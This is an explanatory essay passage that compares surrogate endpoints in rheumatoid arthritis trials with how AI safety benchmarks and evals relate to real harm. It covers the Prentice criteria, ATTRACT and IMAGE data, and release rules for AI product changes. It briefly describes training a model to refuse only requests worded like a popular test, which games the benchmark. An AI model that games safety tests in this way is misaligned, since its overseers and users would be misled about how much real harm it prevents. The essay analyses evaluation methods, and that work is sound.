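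Much of the remaining disability comes from current inflammation and can improve. In *Remission in rheumatoid arthritis*, the mean HAQ-DI was 0.39 for patients in remission, 0.72 for those with low disease activity and 1.24 for those with moderate or high activity. These were different people at one point in time, so the differences don't measure the effect of treatment. But *Physical function continues to improve when clinical remission is sustained* tracked the same patients through 24 weeks of remission, and their mean HAQ-DI fell from 0.28 to 0.20, an improvement that permanent joint damage could not explain.

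Trials need to measure joint damage directly because asking patients how well they function can miss it in the short term. Over a few months, the HAQ-DI mainly follows inflammation and pain, so a drug that relieved both while the joints went on eroding would look like a success. Damage builds up over decades. *Joint damage and disability in rheumatoid arthritis*, a review of treated patients, reports that they had on average 43% of the maximum possible damage after 20 years. On the 448-point scale that is about 190 points, which would correspond to between 0.4 and 1.9 points of disability by the two estimates above. The range is wide, and both estimates come mostly from patients with much less damage, but even the low end is larger than the difference in disability between remission and low disease activity.

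Rheumatologists can order their measures from inflammation in the blood, to joint damage, to disability. Asking for X-rays took them from the first to the second, but X-rays don't measure disability.

### A ladder of outcomes for AI

In AI, people often skip naming the outcome. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which they cannot. "Safe" is a construct, while "refuses to write scam emails" and "people lose less money to scams" are both criteria, but evidence for one criterion is not evidence for the other.

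The scam example gives five rungs.

| Rung | Example | What people can count |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a test prompt | A chatbot writes a scam email for a tester | Refusals and harmful replies, in any number |
| Behaviour in real use | It writes one for an actual user | Harmful requests and replies in a sample of real conversations |
| What a person can do with its help | A beginner produces a scam that would fool people | Success with and without the chatbot, in an experiment |
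| Incident | Someone sends the email and a victim pays | Reports to banks, police or incident databases |
| Harm | The victim loses savings | Money lost, injuries, deaths |

Testers can run thousands of prompts in a day, but outcomes closer to actual harm take longer to measure and give less complete data. Measuring real use requires access to conversations, which the developer usually holds and which contain private information. A malicious user may also look like an ordinary one, since a scammer and a bank employee could both ask for a polite email from a bank. Incident counts depend on victims noticing and reporting what happened. A report rarely shows whether the criminal used AI, which system they used, or whether the same scam would have succeeded without it.

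Arthritis researchers can test a patient's blood, X-ray the same patient's hands and ask how easily that patient fastens buttons and opens jars, so they can compare all the measures person by person. AI researchers mostly can't do this. The person who types a request and the person harmed are often strangers, so it is hard to link a particular conversation to a particular loss.

Researchers have no events to count for rare catastrophes, such as an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3 ÷ *n*. Suppose people have had 100 billion conversations with AI systems and none has led to a catastrophe. The rate is then probably below 3 per 100 billion, but at that limit the next 100 billion conversations would still bring three catastrophes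 on average. This estimate also assumes that future systems are no more dangerous than past ones. Joint damage is much more common. According to the arthritis review, 39% to 73% of patients with early disease develop an erosion in the hands or wrists within five years, so researchers can observe many erosions in a trial of a few hundred people.

Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes have to count events that fall short of one, such as test tasks in which a model gives usable help with a weapon, and argue for each step from there to a catastrophe. The argument may be sound, but they have no record of outcomes to check it against.

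### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Of these, 170 (81%) test only risks that the designers had defined in advance. Another 33 look for new ways to trigger known risks, and just two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the tester sends one message and grades one reply, although a real user can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

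They also found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass/fail rate. Such a rate counts a small failure the same as a disastrous one, just as the 20% figure for both groups in the invented arthritis trial counted every patient who got worse the same, however much worse they got. A model that insults someone could therefore score the same as a model that explains how to make a poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

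Measurement error affects these tests as well. If two models each get 500 different prompts and refuse 96% and 94% of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the 2-point gap could be due to chance. Graders can also be wrong. When Yu and colleagues built a sample benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the AI grader's scores exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 items. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 59% to 88%.

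Another error is to treat scores as proportional to harm. A fall in a model's toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't show that users now face half the harm because, as Yu and colleagues point out, nobody has established how this scale relates to harm. Rheumatologists do have estimates of how much disability corresponds to one point on the Sharp score, although those estimates differ by a factor of five.

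The reviewers suggest a partial remedy, which is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, these categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. Multiplying each category's share of requests by the fraction the model didn't refuse gives about 1 unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate or toxicity. These estimated frequencies differ about sixfold, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

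The harm a system could do also depends on how many people use it. In the mental-health benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of replies about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because the reviewers assumed that it reaches far more teenagers. These are estimates of exposure to poor advice, and nobody observed whether any teenager came to harm.

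Such calculations apply a test score to real use by assuming that a model refuses real users as often as it refuses testers, which may not be true. Yu and colleagues propose treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That is sensible for determined attackers, who can try more tricks than a fixed test contains. But a test made up of hostile prompts could overstate how often a model fails with ordinary users.

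In one example, the reviewers use a test score to estimate a financial cost. They imagine a platform that handles 3.6 million requests a year, about 1% of which are attempts to get around the model's safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the relevant copyright tests, and applying that rate to these attempts gives about 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of these failures lead to legal action, at an average cost of $31,591, the expected liability is roughly $14,000 a year.

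Yu and colleagues intend this estimate only as an order of magnitude. The 1% covers attempts to get round safeguards for any purpose, not just copying protected works, so it is probably too high. If each of the five numbers were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 243. Only one of the five, the failure rate, comes from a safety benchmark.

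## Testing whether the proxy accounts for the effect on the outcome

Researchers can first check whether a proxy and an outcome are correlated, as Aletaha and colleagues did with CRP and joint damage. But a proxy that predicts joint damage can still fail as a surrogate, so researchers also ask how much of a drug's effect on the outcome the proxy accounts for. In a trial of infliximab, the usual measure of clinical response accounted for very little of the drug's effect on joint damage.

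### Why correlation is not enough

In the following invented example, 20% of patients respond to a standard treatment and 60% respond to each of three new drugs. The outcome is whether a patient develops new erosions within a year.

| | Responders with new erosions | Non-responders with new erosions | All patients with new erosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 10% | 40% | 34% |
| Drug A | 10% | 40% | 22% |
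| Drug B | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Drug C | 25% | 55% | 37% |

Responders have healthier joints than non-responders on every treatment, and all three drugs triple the response rate. But drug B protects joints far better than expected from its response rate, and drug C leaves patients with more erosions than the standard treatment does. The response rate correctly predicts the effect on joints only for drug A.

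*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a definition that excludes cases like B and C. A measure is a surrogate if a valid test of whether treatments differ on the measure is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. The definition applies only to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs.

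### The four conditions

Statisticians usually set out Prentice's criteria as four conditions, which are easiest to follow for a yes-or-no outcome. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) worked out that case in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*. Let X be the treatment, S the proxy and T the outcome. P(T | X) is the probability of the outcome for patients on a given treatment, and f(S | X) is the distribution of the proxy among them.

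1. The treatment changes the proxy: f(S | X) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment changes the outcome: P(T | X) ≠ P(T).
3. The proxy predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Once we know the proxy, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: P(T | S, X) = P(T | S).

The fourth condition is the demanding one. A patient's overall risk on a treatment is an average of the risks at each value of the proxy, weighted by how common each value is:

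P(T | X) = Σ P(T | S, X) × P(S | X)

If the fourth condition holds, the treatment can change only the weights. A drug that did not change the response rate could not affect erosions, so a trial that measured only response would not miss a benefit or a harm. Drug A meets this condition because it moves patients from the group with a 40% risk to the group with a 10% risk without changing either risk. Drugs B and C change the risks themselves.

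Few measures are likely to meet this condition exactly. A cancer drug might shrink tumours but also kill some patients through its side effects, so tumour size would fail as a surrogate for survival. Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. They would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without such a cancer had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrowly enough that, among women with one, screened and unscreened women died at the same rate.

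Joint damage poses a further complication because it is a score, not a yes-or-no event. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions are equivalent to his definition only when the measures have two possible values.

### The proportion of treatment effect explained

Researchers can check the fourth condition by comparing patients who have the same value of the proxy but received different treatments. If the treatment still makes a statistically significant difference to the outcome, the proxy fails the condition. If it doesn't, the proxy may meet the condition, or the trial may have been too small to detect the difference. A proxy is therefore more likely to pass this test in a small trial.

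Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of how much the proxy explains, the proportion of treatment effect explained (PTE):

PTE = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ total effect)

The total effect is the difference the treatment makes to the outcome. The adjusted effect is the difference that remains after holding the proxy constant. A PTE of 1 means the proxy accounts for the whole effect, and 0 means it accounts for none of it.

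Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Among those on the drug, 6.9% had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, compared with 8.8% on placebo. On the logarithmic scale that such analyses use, the drug's effect was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol levels one year into the trial and −0.131 after. The PTE was therefore 0.50, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which they considered too wide to be useful.

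The interval was so wide partly because the total effect was only about twice its standard error. In such a trial, a proxy that truly explained the whole effect would have only about a 39% chance of being shown to explain at least half of it. If the total effect were four times its standard error, the chance would be 92%. Showing that the proxy explains at least three quarters would be harder, with a chance of 25% at four standard errors and 73% at eight.

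An upper limit of 5.91 also shows that the PTE is not a true proportion, which would have to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a drug prevents ten heart attacks per thousand patients by lowering cholesterol but causes four through a side effect. The total effect is six fewer heart attacks and the adjusted effect is four more, so the PTE is 1 + 4/6, or 1.67. If the drug instead caused four heart attacks by raising cholesterol and prevented ten in some other way, the PTE would be 1 − 10/6, or −0.67.

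The PTE also depends on the scale the analyst chooses. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the same results produce a PTE of 0.50 if the analyst compares log odds and 0.73 if the analyst compares excess odds. *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained* adds that the estimate is very variable and that the two statistical models behind it, one with the proxy and one without, may not both fit the data.

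Measurement error tends to make the PTE too low, even for a perfect proxy. Cholesterol varies within the same person, so adjusting for a single reading only partly accounts for the drug's effect on it. CRP also fluctuates, so a trial that relied on one CRP reading could have the same problem.

### Infliximab in the ATTRACT trial

ATTRACT, the trial behind the claim that infliximab slows joint damage, enrolled 428 patients who had active rheumatoid arthritis despite taking methotrexate. All of them stayed on methotrexate, and the investigators randomly assigned them to add either a placebo or one of four infliximab regimens (3 or 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, every four or eight weeks).

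*Infliximab and methotrexate in the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis* (2000) reports that over 54 weeks of treatment, 51.8% of patients on infliximab had a clinical response, compared with 17.0% of those on methotrexate alone. The X-ray score worsened by an average of 0.6 points with infliximab and 7.0 points without it. Infliximab therefore improved both the proxy and the outcome, but these averages alone don't show whether the clinical response explained the difference in joint damage.

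In *Evidence of radiographic benefit of treatment with infliximab plus methotrexate*, Smolen, Han and colleagues (2005) divided the patients by whether they had achieved an ACR20 response.

| Mean worsening of the modified Sharp score | Methotrexate alone | Methotrexate and infliximab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR20 responders | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| ACR20 non-responders | 7.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
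| All patients | 7.0 | 0.6 | 6.4 |

Patients who did not respond to infliximab had a fifth as much joint damage as patients who responded to methotrexate alone. A doctor judging by symptoms would have thought the methotrexate group was doing better.

The averages allow a rough calculation of the PTE, which is not a result the investigators reported. Among patients with the same response status, infliximab reduced damage by 5.9 or 6.0 points, or about 5.95. The total effect was 6.4 points, so

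PTE ≈ 1 − (5.95 ÷ 6.4) ≈ 0.07

ACR20 response thus explains about 7% of infliximab's effect on joint damage. A calculation from the response rates gives nearly the same figure. Infliximab produced a response in an extra 35% of patients, and on methotrexate alone, responders had 1.2 points less damage than non-responders. If the drug had worked only by turning non-responders into responders, it would have prevented about 0.35 × 1.2, or 0.4 points, of damage, compared with its total effect of 6.4 points. Calculating a confidence interval would require individual patients' data.

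ACR20 met Prentice's first three conditions, although it predicted damage only weakly, and it failed the fourth. The patients' joints did better than their symptoms suggested. With another drug, the same weakness could hide joints doing worse than the symptoms suggest, as with the invented drug C.

### How far to trust the 7%

Rheumatologists argued about this result for years. Boers (2001), in *Demonstration of response in rheumatoid arthritis patients who are nonresponders*, called the benefit in non-responders a paradox. The 2005 analysis drew a published comment and a reply under the title *Radiographic benefit without clinical improvement in infliximab-treated patients with rheumatoid arthritis* (2005).

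Comparing non-responders could mislead, because patients became responders or non-responders after the treatments were assigned. Random assignment made the two treatment groups similar at the start, but it did not make their non-responders similar. Those on infliximab had failed to improve on a stronger treatment, so their disease may have been unusually hard to treat. The comparison would then understate how much the drug protected their joints. But some may have had pain from other causes and joints at little risk of damage, which would make the drug look better than it was.

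Randomisation limits how misleading the comparison can be, because it lets us estimate that the infliximab patients would have worsened by about 7.0 points on average if they had taken methotrexate alone. If the drug did nothing for the joints of its non-responders, who made up 48% of the group and worsened by 1.2 points, then the other 52% would have worsened by about 12.4 points without it, ten times as much. That is hard to believe, but a smaller difference between responders and non-responders could still change the 7% considerably.

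ACR20 is also a coarse measure. A patient whose swollen joints decrease by 19% counts as a non-responder, just like a patient who gets worse. Smolen and colleagues found small but statistically significant improvements in tender and swollen joints, DAS28 and CRP among the non-responders on infliximab. Part of the 6-point benefit in this group may have come from a reduction in inflammation too small to count as a response. The 7% applies to a yes-or-no ACR20 result, and a continuous measure of inflammation might explain more.

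However, the benefit remained when Smolen and colleagues used stricter definitions of non-response. Infliximab significantly slowed damage in patients who never achieved ACR20 during the 54 weeks, who had no DAS response at either week 30 or week 54, or who showed no improvement in individual clinical measures. The benefit also doesn't seem to depend on a few patients with extreme scores. Smolen and Emery (2011) report in *Infliximab* that the median worsening among persistent non-responders was 3.5 points on methotrexate alone and zero with infliximab.

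There is also a plausible biological explanation, though it is still a hypothesis. TNF may activate bone-dissolving cells only above a certain level. If inflammation can continue at lower levels, a drug could reduce TNF enough to protect the bone but not enough to relieve the swelling and pain.

Damage and inflammation are still somewhat related in patients taking infliximab. Smolen and Emery describe the ASPIRE trial, in 1,004 patients with early disease who had never taken methotrexate before. Among those given methotrexate alone, damage increased almost linearly with disease activity, to about 6 points in patients with high activity. Among those who also received infliximab, damage progressed only when activity stayed high, and even then by less.

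The blood tests showed a similar pattern. On methotrexate alone, patients whose CRP and ESR were both high at the start worsened by 4.7 points, and those with normal results by 1.8. With infliximab, the starting levels had little association with damage. Because these levels were measured before treatment, they don't show how much of the drug's effect a fall in CRP would explain. But they show that a marker's relationship with joint damage on one drug may not hold on another.

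### The same pattern in routine care

Trials admit selected patients and follow them closely, so the pattern might not appear in ordinary clinics. Juhász, Mester and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical and radiological dissociation of anti-TNF plus methotrexate treatment*, looked for it in the ABRAB study, using the records of 84 patients at a Budapest hospital who had early but already erosive disease. Forty-nine took methotrexate alone and 35 took it with a TNF blocker.

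After a year, 31% of patients in each group were in remission by DAS28, but the X-ray score had worsened by 3.2 points a year on methotrexate alone and 0.7 points with a TNF blocker. Equal remission rates could not explain this difference in damage. Among patients whose DAS28 had averaged at least 3.2 during treatment, whom the researchers counted as non-responders, the score worsened by 3.7 points a year on methotrexate alone and 0.7 points with a TNF blocker. Juhász and colleagues mention reports of a similar mismatch between symptoms and damage with other biologics, including tocilizumab.

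ABRAB is much weaker evidence than ATTRACT because doctors chose the treatments. Everyone on a TNF blocker had already failed one or two other DMARDs, while the patients on methotrexate alone had not taken any before. ABRAB could include only patients who had X-rays about a year apart, and the hospital does not routinely take these, so the sample may be unusual. Still, the readers who scored the X-rays did not know which treatment a patient had received, and the result is in the same direction as the trial's.

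### Whether AI evaluators can run this test

An AI safety score could easily fail the fourth condition. Suppose a developer starts closing the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for help with fraud. The number of victims may fall, but the model's refusal rate stays the same because the model has not changed. Or suppose the developer trains the model to refuse requests worded like those in a popular test. The refusal rate then rises, but criminals who word their requests differently get as much help as before.

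To test the condition, an evaluator needs to know which intervention each unit in the study received, its proxy score and its outcome. The ATTRACT investigators had all three for each patient. An AI safety evaluation usually produces one score for a whole system, not one for each person who might be harmed.

This rules out the test even if the developer runs a randomised experiment on its users. Suppose half of them get a version with a refusal rate of 90% and the other half a version with a rate of 96%. All users of the same version have the same proxy score, so the evaluator can never compare two users who have the same score but different versions. Knowing the score is the same as knowing the version, so P(T | S, X) = P(T | S) is automatically true, whether or not the proxy accounts for the effect on the outcome. An arthritis trial would have this problem if the laboratory mixed together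 all the blood from each treatment group and reported one CRP value per group.

The test becomes possible if the proxy and the outcome both vary across users, participants or tasks. Three designs would achieve this.

| Unit | What the evaluator assigns at random | Proxy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | One of two versions of a chatbot | Share of harmful replies in that user's own conversations | Harm to the same user, such as money lost after bad financial advice |
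| A volunteer in an experiment | A chatbot with or without a safeguard | Graded replies that the volunteer receives | How convincing a mock scam the volunteer can produce |
| A task for an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer | The agent with or without a safeguard | Safety grade for the record of the agent's actions | Files deleted or money misspent during that task |

The first design comes closest to measuring real harm, but it misses harm to third parties, such as the victims of a scam that a user sends. The second measures only what people could do with the system's help. The third covers only damage that shows up during or soon after the task. In all three, the proxy is a grade for what the system did in that case. The evaluator would still need to check whether a score on a fixed set of test prompts predicts those grades.

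The study would also have to be large. Suppose one user in 1,000 suffers the harm in a year and a safeguard halves the rate. The study would need about 96,000 users in each group for the effect to be four times its standard error. A company with many millions of users could run a study that large, but an outside researcher probably could not. If the harm affected one user in a million, each group would need about 96 million users.

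Even a large experiment would have the confounding problem that affects the ATTRACT comparison. The evaluator can randomly assign a safeguard to users, but users choose what to ask. Someone who asks about risky investments every day will probably receive more bad advice than someone who never does, and may also lose more money for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The evaluator could reduce this bias by comparing users who made similar requests before the experiment began.

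Most evaluators can't run such a study because they lack the users and records it requires and have only one score per system. To learn whether a better score means less harm, they would have to compare changes in the score with changes in harm across many interventions.

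## Testing whether changes in the proxy predict changes in the outcome

In ATTRACT, one drug protected joints far more than its effect on symptoms suggested. Researchers need to compare the two effects across many drugs, with each trial as a single data point, to predict what the next drug will do. Rheumatologists have run enough trials to do this for joint damage but do not seem to have published such an analysis. A recent paper adapts the method to AI products. Developers of these products can measure outcomes such as solved customer complaints, but few safety evaluators have comparable data on harm.

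### One data point per trial

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues set out the approach in papers published in 1998 and 2000. For each randomised trial, the analyst calculates the treatment's average effect on the proxy and its average effect on the outcome, then tests how well the first predicts the second across trials, a relationship called trial-level association. In cancer research, the proxy might be the time until the disease worsens and the outcome might be overall survival. *A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta-Analysis Model* uses this pair to illustrate a related method.

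Individual-level association instead concerns whether patients with better proxy values also have better outcomes. A set of guidelines for planning trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls for evidence of both individual-level and trial-level association. One of its examples falls short because the researchers justified a measure of artery stiffness only by its correlation with heart disease and death. In a better example, researchers supported the use of blood pressure as a proxy with a combined analysis of randomised trials.

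Five invented arthritis trials are enough to show the calculation.

| Trial | Extra patients who respond (percentage points) | Damage prevented (Sharp points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 3 |
| E | 50 | 4 |

If s is the effect on the proxy and t the effect on the outcome, the strength of the relationship is

R² = Cov(s, t)² ÷ (Var(s) × Var(t))

R² measures how well a straight line predicts effects on the outcome from effects on the proxy, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Here R² is 0.89, and the best-fitting line predicts 0.08 points of damage prevented for each extra percentage point of responders.

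A regulator also needs to know the smallest effect on the proxy from which one can confidently predict some benefit on the outcome, which Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) called the surrogate threshold effect. With a 95% prediction interval, the threshold in this example is about 23 percentage points. A drug that raised the response rate by 15 points would probably prevent about 1.2 points of damage, but the prediction interval would still include zero. The threshold is high despite the strong correlation because five trials leave a lot of uncertainty about the result of a sixth.

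A single trial could not produce a threshold. In ATTRACT, infliximab prevented about 0.18 Sharp points of damage per extra percentage point of responders, but that ratio might be completely different for another drug. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that researchers can rescale almost any variable that a treatment affects so that it matches the treatment's average effect on the outcome. They also explain that the method compares averages because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment, so even infinitely many trials would not reveal how the treatment's effects on the proxy and the outcome correlate across individual patients.

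### What the arthritis trials can tell us

For arthritis, we would want to compare drugs' effects on ACR20, DAS28 or CRP with their effects on X-ray progression. *Exploring the effect on primary endpoints in trials testing targeted therapy interventions* comes close. It combined 115 trials with 55,422 patients and related effects on ACR20 to effects on eight areas of the disease. All eight were associated with ACR20, physical disability most strongly. However, disability is one of the measures that make up ACR20, so part of that association is automatic. In the trials that reported on all eight areas, fatigue had the strongest association instead.

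*Short term efficacy reliably predicts long term clinical benefit in rheumatoid arthritis* used 68 trials to predict drugs' effects on ACR50, the version of ACR20 that requires 50% improvement. Effects at six months were almost identical to those at three months, with a ratio of 0.997, but effects measured before two months predicted later effects poorly. This is a good argument for shorter trials of symptoms, but it isn't evidence about joint damage. *Multivariate meta-analysis of mixed outcomes* combined effects on ACR20, DAS28 and the HAQ in trials of TNF blockers, but it didn't include X-rays either.

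Comparisons between drugs offer indirect, mixed evidence. *Effect of Combination Therapy on Joint Destruction in Rheumatoid Arthritis* reports that analyses of ACR response found no differences between biologics, except that a drug against interleukin-1 was weaker. This fits the paper's own results on joint destruction. But *Systematic review and network meta-analysis* found that, compared with methotrexate alone, adalimumab plus methotrexate reduced a year's progression by 3.8 points, while golimumab plus methotrexate had no significant advantage. If these drugs relieve symptoms equally well, their response rates cannot explain why their effects on joints differ.

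The drugs may differ less than those numbers suggest, because a drug can hardly prevent more damage than the control group suffers. In ATTRACT, infliximab prevented 6.4 of the control group's 7.0 points. In IMAGE, a later trial of 755 patients who had never taken methotrexate, those on methotrexate alone worsened by only 1.08 points. Adding the higher dose of rituximab, a biologic that removes immune cells called B cells, prevented 0.72 of those points. Infliximab therefore prevented about nine times as many points as rituximab, but the gap is smaller as a share of the control group's damage, at 91% and 67%. The two trials also used different versions of the Sharp score, so anyone combining them would first have to choose a common scale, and that choice could change the R² considerably.

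IMAGE is most useful as a comparison of two doses in similar patients.

| Result after a year | Methotrexate alone | With rituximab, 2 × 500 mg | With rituximab, 2 × 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR50 response | 42% | 59% | 65% |
| Fall in DAS28 | 2.06 | 3.05 | 3.21 |
| Fall in HAQ-DI | 0.628 | 0.905 | 0.916 |
| Significantly less joint damage than methotrexate alone? | – | No | Yes (p = 0.0004) |

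Both doses clearly improved symptoms and function, by similar amounts, but only the higher dose significantly slowed joint damage over the year. A regulator who had approved the lower dose on its ACR50 result could have been wrong to expect it to protect the joints as well as the higher dose did.

The lower dose may still protect joints. Damage progressed more slowly on it than on methotrexate alone, and in an exploratory analysis of the second six months, both doses reduced damage. Damage progressed so little in the control group that the trial could have missed a real effect. A direct comparison of the two doses gave better evidence that they differ (p = 0.0369), but this analysis was also exploratory. The investigators speculated that protecting bone requires removing more of the joint's B cells than relieving symptoms does.

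Researchers have mostly tested CRP by comparing patients within treatment groups, rather than comparing treatment effects across trials. *Testing of the Preliminary OMERACT Validation Criteria for a Biomarker* (Keeling, Landewé and colleagues, 2007) reviews this evidence for OMERACT, an international group that develops outcome measures for rheumatology. In a trial of 682 patients who took methotrexate, etanercept or both, a high average CRP was associated with more joint damage only among those on methotrexate alone. In another trial, patients on etanercept alone tended to have less progression of joint damage if their CRP fell more, with a correlation of 0.45. In trials of leflunomide and other older drugs, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.17.

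Members of the group then rated, from 0 to 10, how well randomised trials supported a link between changes in CRP and changes in damage. The average was 4.7. They rated the importance of having such evidence at 9.1.

Keeling and colleagues also wanted the link to hold both within a class of drugs and across classes, and cited blood pressure as a cautionary example. In several trials, calcium channel blockers prevented fewer serious events than two other kinds of drug, although all three lowered blood pressure by similar amounts.

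### From drug trials to changes in AI products

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level association to products built on AI. Companies often check whether a product change helps by running an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which only some users get the change. Running an automated evaluation on sample tasks is quicker. Each past change tested both ways gives one data point, which pairs its effect on the evaluation score with its effect in the A/B test.

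Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses the example of an AI agent that answers customer complaints. The score is the share of replies that an AI judge marks as resolving the complaint correctly. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human taking over or the customer getting back in touch within seven days.

A score can pass Prentice's test by accounting for the whole effect within a trial and still fail to predict effects across changes. Schultzberg proves this by constructing an example with four equally likely kinds of change.

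| Change | Effect on the proxy | Effect on the outcome per point of proxy | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

In each experiment, the change affects the outcome only through the proxy, so Prentice's conditions hold. But a rise of either one or two points in the proxy is as likely to go with harm as with benefit, so someone who knows only the effect on the proxy has to guess whether the change does harm or good.

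A proxy can also fail Prentice's test within an experiment but predict average effects across experiments. Suppose every change shifts the average proxy and the average outcome by the same amount, but each user's proxy value also contains random error. The average effects match perfectly across changes. Within an experiment, though, knowing which version a user received still helps predict their outcome even when we know their proxy value, so the proxy fails the test. We therefore can't tell from ACR20's failure in ATTRACT whether it predicts joint protection across trials.

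### Noise and the release rule

Companies see only estimates of the true effects, and the errors in these estimates make the relationship look weaker. In the complaints example the true R² is 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variation is real. For the outcome, only half is. The R² that the company would calculate from its records is therefore

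0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A team that saw 0.24 might discard a useful score. The team can use its sample sizes to estimate how large the errors are, then subtract their variance. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimates of R² averaged 0.13, and the corrected ones averaged 0.53.

The correction can also make a score look better than it is if the errors in the score and the outcome are correlated, which may happen when a company calculates both from the same conversations. At an error correlation of 0.5, an R² of 0.6 came out as 0.98. Records that include only changes that did well on an earlier test can have the same effect.

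From the corrected figures a company can calculate when to release a change without an A/B test. In Schultzberg's version of the surrogate threshold effect, the change must have at least a 90% chance of improving the outcome. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the score must rise by at least

threshold = a + (1.28 × d − b) × (V ÷ C)

Here a and b are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, V is the variance of the measured effects on the score, C is the covariance of the true effects, and d is the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty about the outcome once the score is known. In the example this gives 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × (5 ÷ 0.465), or about 2.94 percentage points. The company releases changes that raise the score by more than that, drops those that lower it by more than 3.02 points, and A/B tests the rest.

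| True R² | Rise in score needed for release | Released untested | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, more than half of the changes need an A/B test. These figures also assume that the company knows the true relationship. When Schultzberg estimated it from sets of 100 simulated past changes, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among releases, the rate exceeded 5% for one set in five. With sets of 400 past changes, it exceeded 5% for about one in seventeen.

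The rule limits how often a released change fails to improve the outcome, but not how much harm such a change does. This may be acceptable for customer complaints, but it is a serious gap for safety, where one very harmful change could outweigh many small improvements.

### A judge that treats two versions differently

Adding more test tasks reduces random error but not the AI judge's bias. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of good replies and correctly rejects 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate for the old and new versions, it shrinks every measured effect by 15%, so R² stays the same.

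Now suppose that a change raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but the new version writes in a style that makes the judge miss a few more of them, so that it recognises only 87%. The share of replies it approves is then

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2.0 points appears as a decline of 0.25. Adding more tasks would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

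Arthritis trials guard against this by not telling the X-ray readers which drug a patient took. Hiding the version from an AI judge is less effective, because the bias comes from the replies themselves. Schultzberg recommends having people label replies from both versions, so that the company can measure the judge's accuracy on each.

### Which changes belong together

The calculation assumes that past changes and the next one come from the same intervention class, a group of changes similar enough to share one relationship between proxy and outcome. Combining classes provides more data, but it can produce a strong correlation even when there is none within any single class.

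Suppose one class of change lowers both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and another raises both by 3. Within each class, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so R² is 0. If an analyst combines equal numbers of changes from each class, the gap between the class averages adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance. R² becomes 9² ÷ (10 × 10), or 0.81. The analyst can use the score to tell the two classes apart, but not to choose between two changes of the same class.

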